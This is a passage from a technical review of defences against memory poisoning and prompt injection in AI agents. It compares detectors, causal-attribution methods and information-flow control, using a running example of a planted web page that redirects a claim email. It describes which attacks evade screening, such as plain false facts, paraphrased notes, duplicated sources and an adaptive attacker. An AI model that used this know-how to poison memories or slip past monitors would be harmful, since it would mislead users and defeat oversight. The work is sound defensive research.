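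### Attacks that never contained a command

MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, tests detectors on the text that the agent reads before it stores anything. It has 3,240 attacks in six classes, along with 2,997 harmless examples. The tasks cover seven areas, including email, web browsing and running code.

The researchers ran the attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, a second model checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's message, even if reworded. If it did, the researchers started a new session with a related request and checked whether the message affected the response. In the table, "used later" is the share of messages reaching memory that affected this later response. OpenClaw does not create reusable procedures, so the last class does not apply to it.

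| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | Strong | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | Strong | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | Strong | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that fits the agent's rules for saving | Weak | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
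| Fake record of a past task | Weak | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Unsafe step in a reusable procedure | Weak | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the success rate of the whole attack. For false facts, it is 0.5 percent on OpenClaw and 27 percent on HERMES. Both agents used the same model, but HERMES saves to memory more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry.

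A strong-signal attack contains a command or another recognisable pattern, while a weak-signal attack looks like ordinary information. Dash and colleagues report detection by signal strength, not for each of the six classes. Besides PIGuard and PromptArmor, they tested DataFilter and CommandSans, which remove instructions from incoming text.

| Detector | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | False positive rate |
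|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

Every detector found fewer of the weak-signal attacks. Summarising can't explain this, because the detectors read the original text. The supplier's plain sentence about a new address is a weak-signal attack, so a detector could easily miss it on Monday as well as on Thursday.

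The percentages for PIGuard, CommandSans and PromptArmor are consistent with a sample of 180 strong-signal attacks, 120 weak-signal attacks and 300 harmless texts, rather than the full benchmark. If that was the sample, PromptArmor's 42.5 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

Dash and colleagues overstate their results when they call weak-signal attacks "semantically indistinguishable from legitimate content". If the texts were indistinguishable, no detector could have a recall above its false positive rate. PromptArmor's recall on these attacks was 42.5 percent with a false positive rate of 1 percent, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.4 between the attacks and legitimate content. Some of the attacks also look odd to a careful reader. For example, one network guide presents re-entering a password at an unfamiliar web address as standard procedure.

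They also conclude from the retraining results that the weakness is structural. PromptArmor's results fit that conclusion, since it didn't improve. PIGuard, however, went from detecting 18 percent of weak-signal attacks to 47 percent, though it also raised more false alarms and did slightly worse on strong-signal attacks. The gain may not carry over to real attackers, since a model generated the benchmark's texts from a fixed template for each class. But it shows that a small classifier can learn to recognise some planted facts.

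### The same attack before and after storage

Xie and colleagues, whose 486 cross-session cases appeared in the first section, ran four detectors both in the session that introduced the attack and in the later session where the stored version reappeared. If storage always made detection harder, the detectors should have done worse in the later session.

Two detectors caught more in the later session than in the first. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 14.8 to 36.2 percent, and the original Prompt Guard's rose from 3.7 to 15.3 percent. Prompt Guard 2 caught almost nothing in either session (0.0 and 0.4 percent). The rate for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built mainly to recognise harmful topics, fell from 3.7 to 0.4 percent.

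This does not contradict the limit on text-only detectors, because all four were probably far below it to begin with. The two samples also differ, since the later one includes only attacks that the agent stored and later loaded. A stored entry might also be easier to flag because the memory writer has removed the surrounding text or phrased a one-off request as a standing rule. Xie and colleagues don't test these explanations, and they give no false positive rates, so PIGuard's 36.2 percent could have come with many false alarms.

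Even the best result in the later session missed nearly two-thirds of the attacks. In the first session, the agents' own models did about as well as the best detector. About 23 percent of attempts failed to reach storage. The agent explicitly refused in 71 percent of those failures, or roughly 16 percent of all attempts.

### A false statement with nothing else wrong

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) removed every other clue a detector could use. It added 360 short, false exchanges to the chat histories in LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests how well assistants remember past conversations. In one, the assistant says the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number is 20. The exchanges contained no instructions, and a model wrote them in a single pass without testing them against the memory system. They made up 1.2 percent of the stored material, but the share of questions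 answered correctly fell from 85 to 30 percent.

The memory system, Aegis, screens each entry with pattern checks and a language model before storing it, but it refused none of the 360. Karunanidhi argues that no detector that checks only the text could do much better, because it would need the real number of playlists, and if that were available, the agent would hardly need the memory. His company makes Aegis, so he has little reason to exaggerate this failure.

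The same screening caught 208 of 250 indirect injections (83.2 percent), which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. But 155 of those detections came from pattern checks for passwords and keys, because the attacks contained strings that resembled them. The paper's abstract reports the 83.2 percent alongside a false positive rate of 1.5 percent on harmless sentences full of suspicious words, but that rate is for a version without the language model. With the language model, the false positive rate was 3.5 percent.

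### Where detectors still work

Detectors do best when the attacker's instruction keeps its original wording. In Karunanidhi's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted as a detector, caught 93.2 percent of the indirect injections and flagged none of 1,500 ordinary harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the same injections, so the choice of detector matters greatly even before any rewriting.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found similar results when they used language models to scan documents. They studied *sleeper memory poisoning*, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user that stays unused until a related request. They inserted attacks from 20 templates into 900 documents, including 200 not in English. The best scanner, Gemma 4 26B, flagged at least 99.9 percent of the documents in each set with no false alarms. It also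 located the attack well enough for software to cut it out and keep the rest of the document in 95.5 to 98.5 percent of cases. The smaller Gemma 4 E2B flagged only 68 to 86 percent.

Catching the document matters because the attack often succeeds when nothing stops it. On assistants that write their own memories, the paper's strongest attack planted false preferences and beliefs in 64.2 percent of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8 percent on GPT-5.5. Across five models, the whole attack succeeded 41 to 74 percent of the time in later conversations on a related subject, but at most 1 percent of the time on unrelated subjects. Someone who watched the assistant's behaviour for a few days might therefore notice nothing.

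The most promising results for activation probes come from the same study. Pulipaka and colleagues used 125 documents to make 125 harmless examples and 250 that contained an attack, and trained probes on six open models. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best type of single-layer probe scored between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model.

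Those scores apply to documents that still contained the attack. The probes were not tested on stored notes, where the instruction that triggered the internal pattern may be gone. The scores also depend on the type of probe. In a test of whether probes transfer between models, simpler linear probes scored only 0.77 to 0.88 on the models they were trained on. A high AUROC also does not guarantee a usable detector, because an operator has to pick one threshold and accept the false alarms at that threshold.

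Another approach is to tell the assistant which text to distrust. Pulipaka and colleagues put markers around each document and instructed the assistant not to form memories from its contents alone. With both measures, the strongest attack planted preferences and beliefs in at most 3.4 percent of attempts on four of the six models. The rate was 16 percent on GPT-5.4 and 68.2 percent on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The markers show the model where text came from, which may not be clear from the words themselves, but they only help while the software still has a record of which text came from outside.

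### What screening costs

Karunanidhi found that classifiers running on an ordinary processor took roughly 200 milliseconds per text, while pattern checks took tens of microseconds. A large model like the one behind PromptArmor needs far more computing power, and it has to process every page and email the agent reads.

False alarms can be a bigger problem than the delay. Two detectors built on DeBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, flagged 42.8 percent of harmless sentences that contained words typical of injections. An agent that screened its memory with one of them would have trouble retaining information about computer security, including its user's security settings.

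If one text in a hundred contained an attack and PromptArmor performed as it did on MPBench, about 41 percent of its alarms would be correct. For CommandSans before retraining, the figure would be about 1 percent.

### Reading, writing or retrieval

A defender can run a detector when the agent reads a text, when it writes a memory or when it retrieves one. Reading is the best time to catch a hidden instruction, because the agent has not yet rewritten it. Running the detector then helps little with a plain false statement, which looks as ordinary in the original text as in the stored memory.

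When the agent writes a memory, the detector can compare the proposed entry with the session that produced it if the software gives it both, but some designs don't. In one design that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, a separate model writes the memories and receives only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the document. A detector with the same input would have no document to inspect.

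The choice of which model writes the memories can matter more than adding a detector. Pulipaka and colleagues had five small models write memories from the same conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's message in 24.3 percent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8 percent. The more cautious models often stored nothing in borderline cases. They may also have lost information the user wanted to keep, but the comparison did not measure this.

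A check at retrieval can take into account what the agent is about to do with the note. The defender can then save the closest checks for important notes, such as those that a payment or an email may depend on. PIGuard's better result in the later session suggests that a second check is worth having, though the 14.8 percent in the first session shows that neither check can guarantee much.

### Detectors built for memory

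Several systems from late 2026 examine memory entries. *MemSentry* (2026) evaluates each memory operation before the agent commits it. It also describes two related systems, MIVL and MEMSHIELD. MIVL scores a proposed entry on signs such as commanding language, a shift in meaning and conflict with existing memories, while MEMSHIELD looks for groups of retrieved entries that work together. Looking at groups makes sense because individually harmless fragments can be harmful in combination, as *DriftGuard* (2026) notes of one recent attack. DriftGuard tries to estimate how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour.

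Other detectors flag entries that look unusual compared with the rest of the memory. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) argues that an attacker can make a false entry look ordinary, or plant so many similar entries that they become the norm. The attacker would not need to do either with the note about the supplier, because a purchasing agent's memory is already full of suppliers and addresses.

A check for contradictions has a better chance of catching that note. If the memory already held the supplier's old address for claims, the new one would conflict with it, and the agent could ask the user before sending anything. But suppliers do change their addresses, and a genuine change would cause the same conflict. Such updates are common enough that 78 of LongMemEval's 500 questions cover them. To find out whether the supplier or a thief changed the address, the defender needs information from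 outside the memory, which could be obtained by calling the supplier on a number the user already had.

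## Can influence be detected when none of the source's words remain?

Text comparison works only if the action contains some trace of the source, and an injection detector relies on suspicious wording in the source. Both can fail when an agent cancels an order after reading a false report that the supplier is bankrupt. A defender can still look for influence by comparing what the agent did with what it would have done without the report.

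The second run never happened, so a detection method has to predict it, approximate it or carry it out. The available methods differ mainly in which of these they do and in how much access to the model they need.

### The supplier example without the note

Cai and colleagues' test replaces the source's text with neutral content and checks whether the sink call disappears or its arguments change. In symbols, where Π is the actual run, Π′ the run with neutral content and *j* the sink call, the text had influence if

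*tool*ⱼ ∉ Π′ or *args*ⱼ(Π′) ≠ *args*ⱼ(Π)

In the harder version of the supplier example, Monday's page says only that claims go to the supplier's regional office. The memory writer stores "User sends late-delivery claims to the regional office." On Thursday the agent reads that note, finds the office in the user's contact list and emails the order record there. A defender then replaces the note with "No relevant information found" and reruns Thursday's session. If the agent now emails the supplier's usual address, the changed recipient shows that the note influenced the email. The order number stays the same because it came from the user's request.

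This test connects the email to the note, but not to Monday's page. To connect the email to the page, the defender also needs to rerun Monday's session or have a record that the note came from the page. NeuroTaint keeps such a record in its graph.

Because a model's choices are partly random, influence is better described as a change in probability. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, define the "control effect" of outside text on a tool call *c* as

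CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p* is the probability of the call given everything the agent has read, and *p*₀ is its probability when the outside text still supplies facts but no longer steers the agent. If *p* is 0.9 and *p*₀ is 0.03, the control effect is log 30, or about 3.4. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal these probabilities, so a defender usually has to estimate the effect from the agent's visible actions.

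### A judge that predicts the second run

NeuroTaint uses a language model as a judge to predict whether the agent would still have made the call without the source's text. The judge receives the agent's history and a copy in which a placeholder replaces that text. It returns a yes or no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. One of the paper's examples describes querying the agent again, but under the printed prompt the judge only makes a prediction.

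This needs only the agent's log, not access to its model. NeuroTaint makes one query per source, averaging 457 tokens, or roughly 340 English words. That leaves little room for two versions of a long history, so either the benchmark's runs are short or the judge receives only part of them.

NeuroTaint detected 37 of 40 control-influence cases, but with so small a sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 97 percent. In the three cases it missed, the source redirected the agent indirectly and left little evidence in the final call. The judge may not have been needed for all 37 detections, since some of these cases also leave an address or another string that text comparison could match. Cai and colleagues say that removing the causal test substantially reduces recall, but they report no run without it.

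The judge's confidence is also hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues describe it as self-reported and don't claim that it is calibrated, so verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 may not be correct about 90 percent of the time. An operator who acted only on verdicts above 0.9 would therefore not know how many errors to expect. The judge also reads the attacker's text, which might mislead the judge as it misled the agent.

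### Could trusted documents have produced the same answer?

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from inputs that already carry labels such as "trusted" and "untrusted". A cautious system would label an output untrusted if the model had read anything untrusted. Their method keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. With two labels, it works like this:

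1. The model writes an output *y* from the user's prompt *x* and the full context *C*.
2. A program measures how probable the same output would be if the context contained only the trusted documents, *C*′.
3. If the output is still nearly as probable, the model writes a new one from *C*′ alone, and the program returns it with the trusted label. Otherwise the output stays untrusted.

The program measures this with perplexity (PPL), which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the output's tokens. The criterion is

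PPL(*y* | *x*, *C*′) − PPL(*y* | *x*, *C*) ≤ *λ*

where *λ* is the tolerance. If the mean probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.43, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 that the researchers used in their agent test. A fall to 0.5 would raise it to 2, which is too much.

Averaging over the whole output can hide a large change in one important token. Suppose an email has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and removing the untrusted note cuts the probability of one token in the recipient's address to 0.001. Perplexity rises by only about 0.04, so the program would classify the trusted documents as sufficient even though the note had determined the recipient.

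This mistake does no harm in the full method, because the model writes the email again without the note in its input. But an auditor who reads the log after the agent has sent the email has only the wrong verdict.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 agent conversations, 20 of which could safely have received the trusted label. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the method upgraded 17 of those 20 and one other by mistake. With the 70-billion-parameter version, it upgraded 19 and two others by mistake. It did less well on questions about news articles, finding 57 percent of the possible upgrades with the smaller model and 39 percent with the larger. The results also depended strongly on *λ*.

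Asking the model which documents had influenced its answer found 9 of the 20 upgrades in the agent conversations with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. In a harder test, each question came with 14 documents and the program had to find every smallest set that sufficed. Comparing probabilities gave exactly the right answer for 86 percent of questions with either model, while asking the model did so for 2 percent with the smaller and 13 percent with the larger. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models should do better, but the gap is a reason to check a judge's predictions against real reruns.

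### Hiding what the next action doesn't need

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to each tool call. A screener first picks out the parts of the history that the next step needs. If all of them are trusted, the software hides every untrusted part of the history from the agent and lets it proceed. If any of them is untrusted, the agent may still read it, but the user must then confirm any sensitive call.

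Suppose the note about the regional office carries an untrusted label. If the screener marks it as relevant, the user has to approve the email. If the screener fails to mark it, the agent doesn't receive the note and sends the email to the usual address. A screening mistake can therefore make the task fail without giving the attacker control. This protection depends on the label, because RTBAS treats unlabelled text as trusted.

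One version of the screener is a judge model that reads the history with numbered markers around each part. The other computes attention features with a small open model and passes them to a trained classifier. The agent has to draft its next message before the attention version can run, because that version looks for links between the draft and the history.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, both versions of RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, the judge reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by less than 1 percent, and the attention screener reduced it by 3 percent. Without attacks, the reductions were 10 and 7.4 percent. On the Slack tasks, which often involve acting on what a website says, completion fell to 22 percent with the judge and 33 percent with the attention screener. The test skipped every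 call that needed confirmation, so a real user could have let the agent finish some of these tasks by confirming the calls.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored card. The rates they report correspond to three needless requests for confirmation with the judge and six with the attention screener. In four tasks, each version failed to ask when it should have. The judge identified exactly the right categories of private data for 70 percent of tool calls. The attention screener did so for 57.3 percent, barely more than the 56.7 percent achieved by assuming that every call uses all the private data.

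On the banking tasks, both versions roughly doubled the number of tokens, the running time and the price.

### Attention as a score

Attention weights are the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes as a model processes a later one. They are a tempting measure of influence because a single pass through an open model produces all of them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, average them. For a context token *i* and an action *a*, the score is

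Attn(*i*, *a*) = (1 / (*L* · *H* · |*a*|)) Σ *w*(*i*, *j*, *l*, *h*)

where *w* is the weight that token *j* of the action gives to token *i* in layer *l* and attention head *h*. The sum covers all |*a*| tokens of the action, all *L* layers and all *H* heads per layer. If the agent runs on a closed model, another model can read the same text and supply the weights.

Attention scores for single tokens are noisy, and parts of a malicious instruction can score low. Some tokens, such as full stops, attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore look for short stretches of text with high average scores and pass them, with the text around them, to AgentWatcher's rule-checking model. On AgentDojo, this combination reduced attack success from 22 percent to at most 1 percent, while task completion fell from 73 to 71 percent. These results don't measure how accurate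 the attention scores are without the rule check.

Other measurements suggest caution about using attention to detect influence. Zhong and colleagues used a variant of attention, scaled from 0 to 1, that approximates how much harder an output becomes to predict when a token is hidden. They compared its values for inputs that a tool call depended on and inputs that it did not. A cut-off at 0.2 would have missed 14 percent of the real dependencies for GPT-4o and 44 percent for Claude. In an example from *GIF* (2026), an address in a user's notes had no effect on the output but still received 9 percent of the attention in the model's last layer. GIF instead measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, and it correctly gave the address a score of zero.

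### Running the agent again

AttriGuard makes the comparison before each tool call by having the agent repeat the current step with a modified copy of the outside text. It keeps the earlier actions fixed because two complete reruns could diverge for reasons unrelated to the text.

The modified copy keeps the facts but weakens anything that sounds like a command. A rewriting model turns code-like structures into prose and changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent." If the agent, given this copy, calls the same tool with the same arguments, AttriGuard allows the original call. If the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the agent doesn't call that tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call.

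He and colleagues report that four standard attacks on AgentDojo had a 0 percent success rate against AttriGuard. They then let an automated attacker revise its text up to 200 times in each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and six when it used Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 18 and 25 against PromptArmor. AttriGuard needs only ordinary access to the model, but the average task took about three times as long with it.

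AttriGuard would probably miss the supplier's page because its rewriting is meant to preserve plain statements such as "Late-delivery claims now go to the regional office." The repeated step would produce the same email, so AttriGuard would approve it. A neutral placeholder would reveal the influence because it removes the fact as well.

Keeping the earlier actions fixed has another drawback. If the note has already led the agent to look up the regional office, that lookup stays in the history when the agent repeats the next step. The agent may then choose the office again, even without the note. *CausalFlow* (2026), a tool for finding the causes of failed runs, instead replaces one step and reruns all the later ones. That lets an early change take its full effect, but it also gives random differences more time to accumulate. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed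 Counterfactual* (2026) states the need for real reruns in its title.

| Method | Access needed | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | The agent's log | One prediction per source, if text comparison finds nothing |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Labelled inputs and token probabilities | With two labels, one to score the output and one to rewrite it |
| RTBAS, judge | Labelled inputs | One before each message |
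| RTBAS, attention | Labelled inputs and a small open model | A draft of each message, plus a pass through the small model |
| AgentWatcher | Attention weights from an open model | One pass for the weights and one rule check per action |
| AttriGuard | Ordinary access to the agent's model | One repeated step per round of tool calls, plus rewriting and sometimes a judge |

### Two sources that hide each other

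Suppose the agent has read two untrusted pages, and both say that claims go to the regional office. If a defender removes either page, the agent still follows the other. A defender who tests the pages one at a time therefore finds no influence, although the agent would have used the usual address if it had read neither page.

NeuroTaint tests sources one at a time, so it is vulnerable to this problem. The paper does cover the opposite case, in which the agent acts only if both sources are present. Removing either source then changes the action, so NeuroTaint reports both.

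Removing one document at a time can give misleading results. In a test question from Siddiqui and colleagues, documents A and D together contain the answer, and so do A, B and C. Removing B, C or D alone therefore changes nothing, so only A appears to matter. Testing every combination would avoid this problem, but 14 documents have 16,384 combinations.

A solution that takes less computation is to remove all the untrusted content at once. This shows whether any of it mattered, but not which page did. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the responsibility among sources by estimating Shapley values. A source's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the sources could be added. In the example with two pages, each page gets half the credit, whereas removing them one at a time gives each zero.

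Duplicates are likely in persistent memory, since an agent can save the same claim in several notes. An attacker can also create them by publishing the claim on several pages.

### Random changes and misleading placeholders

An agent can act differently on two runs with identical input. He et al. saw this even with the model's randomness set to zero and the random seed fixed. They suspect that providers sometimes send requests to different versions of a model or to different hardware. When AttriGuard required the calls from the two runs to match exactly, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 71 to 65 percent.

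More runs make influence easier to detect, but small effects require many runs. If a note raises the probability of an email from 0.05 to 0.9, a few runs with and without the note will usually show the difference. If it raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, a defender needs about 60 runs with the note and 60 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. That many runs may be acceptable when investigating a theft, but hardly practical before every email.

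The placeholder can also change the task. An agent that reads "No relevant information found" may search elsewhere or ask the user. If the user asked the agent to book the hotel described on a page, replacing the page with the placeholder will prevent the booking whether or not the page is malicious. Replacing the regional office with another plausible recipient would test more narrowly whether the note determines the address, but someone would have to write a suitable replacement for each case.

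### Honest information has influence too

A user who asks an agent to pay Alice may let the agent look up her account number. The number necessarily influences the payment, but the user still chose who gets the money. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases like this. Both cases in a pair had the same action, but the user supplied the necessary detail in one and a legitimate tool supplied it in the other.

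They scored the actions with a method based on *CausalArmor* (2026), which removes parts of the input in turn and measures how much each removal affects the model's output. The score falls when an action depends more on outside text and less on the user's request, so a low score is meant to indicate an attack. Moving the detail from the user to the tool lowered the score in all 24 pairs with both scoring models, by an average of 1.2 points with Llama and 1.0 with Gemma. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, lowered the score by only about 0.5 with either model.

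No threshold cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions. With thresholds set to flag no authorised actions, the score flagged 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

AgentWatcher did better when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions. AttriGuard blocked 47 percent of authorised calls and 36 percent of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge was stricter with the unauthorised calls it reviewed, but more than half of the unauthorised calls matched the repeated step exactly and never reached the judge.

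AttriGuard did better in complete runs. With contradictory text in the context, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases. But in all nine cases where it blocked a legitimate call, the agent failed to complete the authorised action. Ahad and colleagues ran these tests on only 14 tasks, repeating each several times.

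The note about the regional office would influence Thursday's email just as much if a thief had written the page as if the supplier had, so a causal test can't distinguish the two cases. The test can still make a request for confirmation more useful. The agent can tell the user that it chose the regional office because of a web page it read on Monday, instead of only asking whether to send the email.

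## Does labelling everything the model has read solve the problem?

A defender who can't tell which page influenced an email can assume that every page in the agent's context did. *Information-flow control* (IFC) is based on this assumption. The agent's software labels all the data the agent reads, gives everything the model writes a label derived from the whole context, and checks the labels before the agent takes any action with consequences.

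Labelling everything the model has read covers cases that text comparison and injection detectors miss, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Much of the research on information flow control (IFC) for agents is therefore about keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### How labels combine

An *integrity* label records whether an outsider could have written or influenced a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A *confidentiality* label records who may read the data, for example as a list of people.

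If the software derives *z* from *x* and *y*, it gives *z* the join of their labels:

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. Combining trusted (T) and untrusted (U) data gives untrusted data, written T ⊔ U = U. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both. Dorothy Denning set out this approach for ordinary programs in 1976.

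Everything in a language model's context counts as an input, so the output's label is the join of all the labels there. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two policies that software can then check before a tool call. One allows an action with consequences only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. The other allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

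### The supplier's address, with labels

On Monday, the software labels the supplier's page untrusted. The memory writer has the page in its context, so its note is untrusted too. A system like *SPA* (2026) keeps labels between queries. If the note still has its label when it returns to the agent's context on Thursday, that context becomes untrusted, and the first policy stops the email to the new address.

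Paraphrase can't defeat this rule because the label doesn't depend on the wording. The memory writer could translate the page or reduce it to "claims go to the regional office", and the note would still be labelled untrusted. The rule would also stop the agent from cancelling an order after reading a false report, even if the cancellation contained only the order number.

The software would also stop the agent if the supplier had written the page. The agent couldn't even email the supplier's usual address, because the software treats everything after the note as influenced by it.

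The second policy can let some of these emails through. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow a message that satisfies either policy. If the order record lists the usual address as a permitted reader, the agent can send it there even when its context is untrusted, while the new address stays blocked. But if the regional office is also on the list, the agent can send the record to the office because of text on the page.

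### FIDES hides the text from the planner

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft to keep the planner's context trusted for as long as possible. The planner is the model that chooses the next action. FIDES works like this:

1. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
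2. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
3. If the task requires someone to read the contents, the planner can send a question to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of its inputs.
4. The planner can also open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the policy.

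The programmer Simon Willison had proposed the split between a planner and a quarantined model in 2023, as the "dual LLM pattern".

On Thursday, FIDES would put the note in a variable. The planner could email the usual address without reading the note. Or it could use the quarantined model to extract where claims go, store the answer, "the regional office", in a second variable, and look that up in the contact list. FIDES would label the result untrusted because one of the lookup's inputs was untrusted, even though the address came from the user's contacts.

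A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block this email. Costa and colleagues describe such a policy, but the policies they tested did not check arguments, so their results don't show how much work it would block.

The developers of FIDES tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They reported that 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

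| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four sets of tasks, labels and checks cut task completion from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables, raised it to 50 percent. FIDES gained little on the travel tasks because many of their tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context. GPT-4o also often misused the variables in these tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of them.

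In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in March 2025, the planner writes a program from the user's request before it reads any outside data. For Thursday's request, it might write:

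```
address = ask_quarantined("Where do late-delivery claims go?", memory)
record  = get_order("4471")
send_email(address, record)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks a label for each value. The note can determine `address`, but it can't add a fourth step. When the program reaches `send_email`, the recipient's label shows that the address came from untrusted memory, so the interpreter can refuse the call.

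Tracking single values is more precise than labelling a whole context. If the program had also emailed a colleague about lunch, that message would have kept its own labels. But the planner can't revise its plan after reading something, whereas the planner in FIDES can open a variable and accept the restrictions.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets the variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes `rich` never runs, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret, although its value reveals that the balance is high. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a piece of text.

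A fixed plan gives little protection if the plan is to follow a file's instructions. In two runs with CaMeL's policy checks off, the task was to follow such instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file, which gave the file's author control of the steps.

### What a proof can guarantee

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for any agent program, including one that writes and runs new code. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. A program can send text to a model and branch or clear a conversation, so a programmer can build a quarantined model from these operations. They proved the guarantee in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, and the proof covers the interpreter that runs the agent.

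In words, changing the untrusted inputs does not change what a trusted observer sees, except that it can stop the program from finishing. A trusted observer here is someone who sees only the outputs labelled trusted. In symbols:

if *C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ and *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁, then ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C*₀, *e*₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C*₁, *e*₁⟧ₘ

*C* is the conversation so far, *e* is the program, and *pc* is the label on the decisions that led to this point. The observer sees data up to level *m*, and ∼ₘ means that two starting points differ only in data this observer can't see. The double brackets give the probability of each outcome, as the observer sees it.

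The symbol ⌣ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities are compatible if a third set, adding up to at most 1, gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them. Suppose the agent emails the usual address with probability 0.9 when the supplier's page is honest and 0.7 when it is malicious, and otherwise stops. These are compatible because a third set could give that email 0.9. If the malicious page instead made the agent email the new address with probability 0.9, the two sets would be incompatible, because the third would have to give each email 0.9, for a total of 1.8. The theorem therefore rules out the redirected email but allows the page to make the agent fail more often.

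When a program always finishes, compatible probabilities are equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.2 in the first example.

An attacker can still stop the agent from working. The theorem also does not cover outputs labelled untrusted, so a summary of a malicious page may be false. If the user reads that summary on Monday and types the new address from it into a request on Thursday, the agent receives the address as trusted data. The theorem holds only if someone has labelled the sources correctly and put a check at every sink.

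FIDES has a narrower guarantee. Costa and colleagues prove that labelled data can't flow directly to a forbidden place, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data. They argue that ruling this out as well would block too much.

### The price of caution

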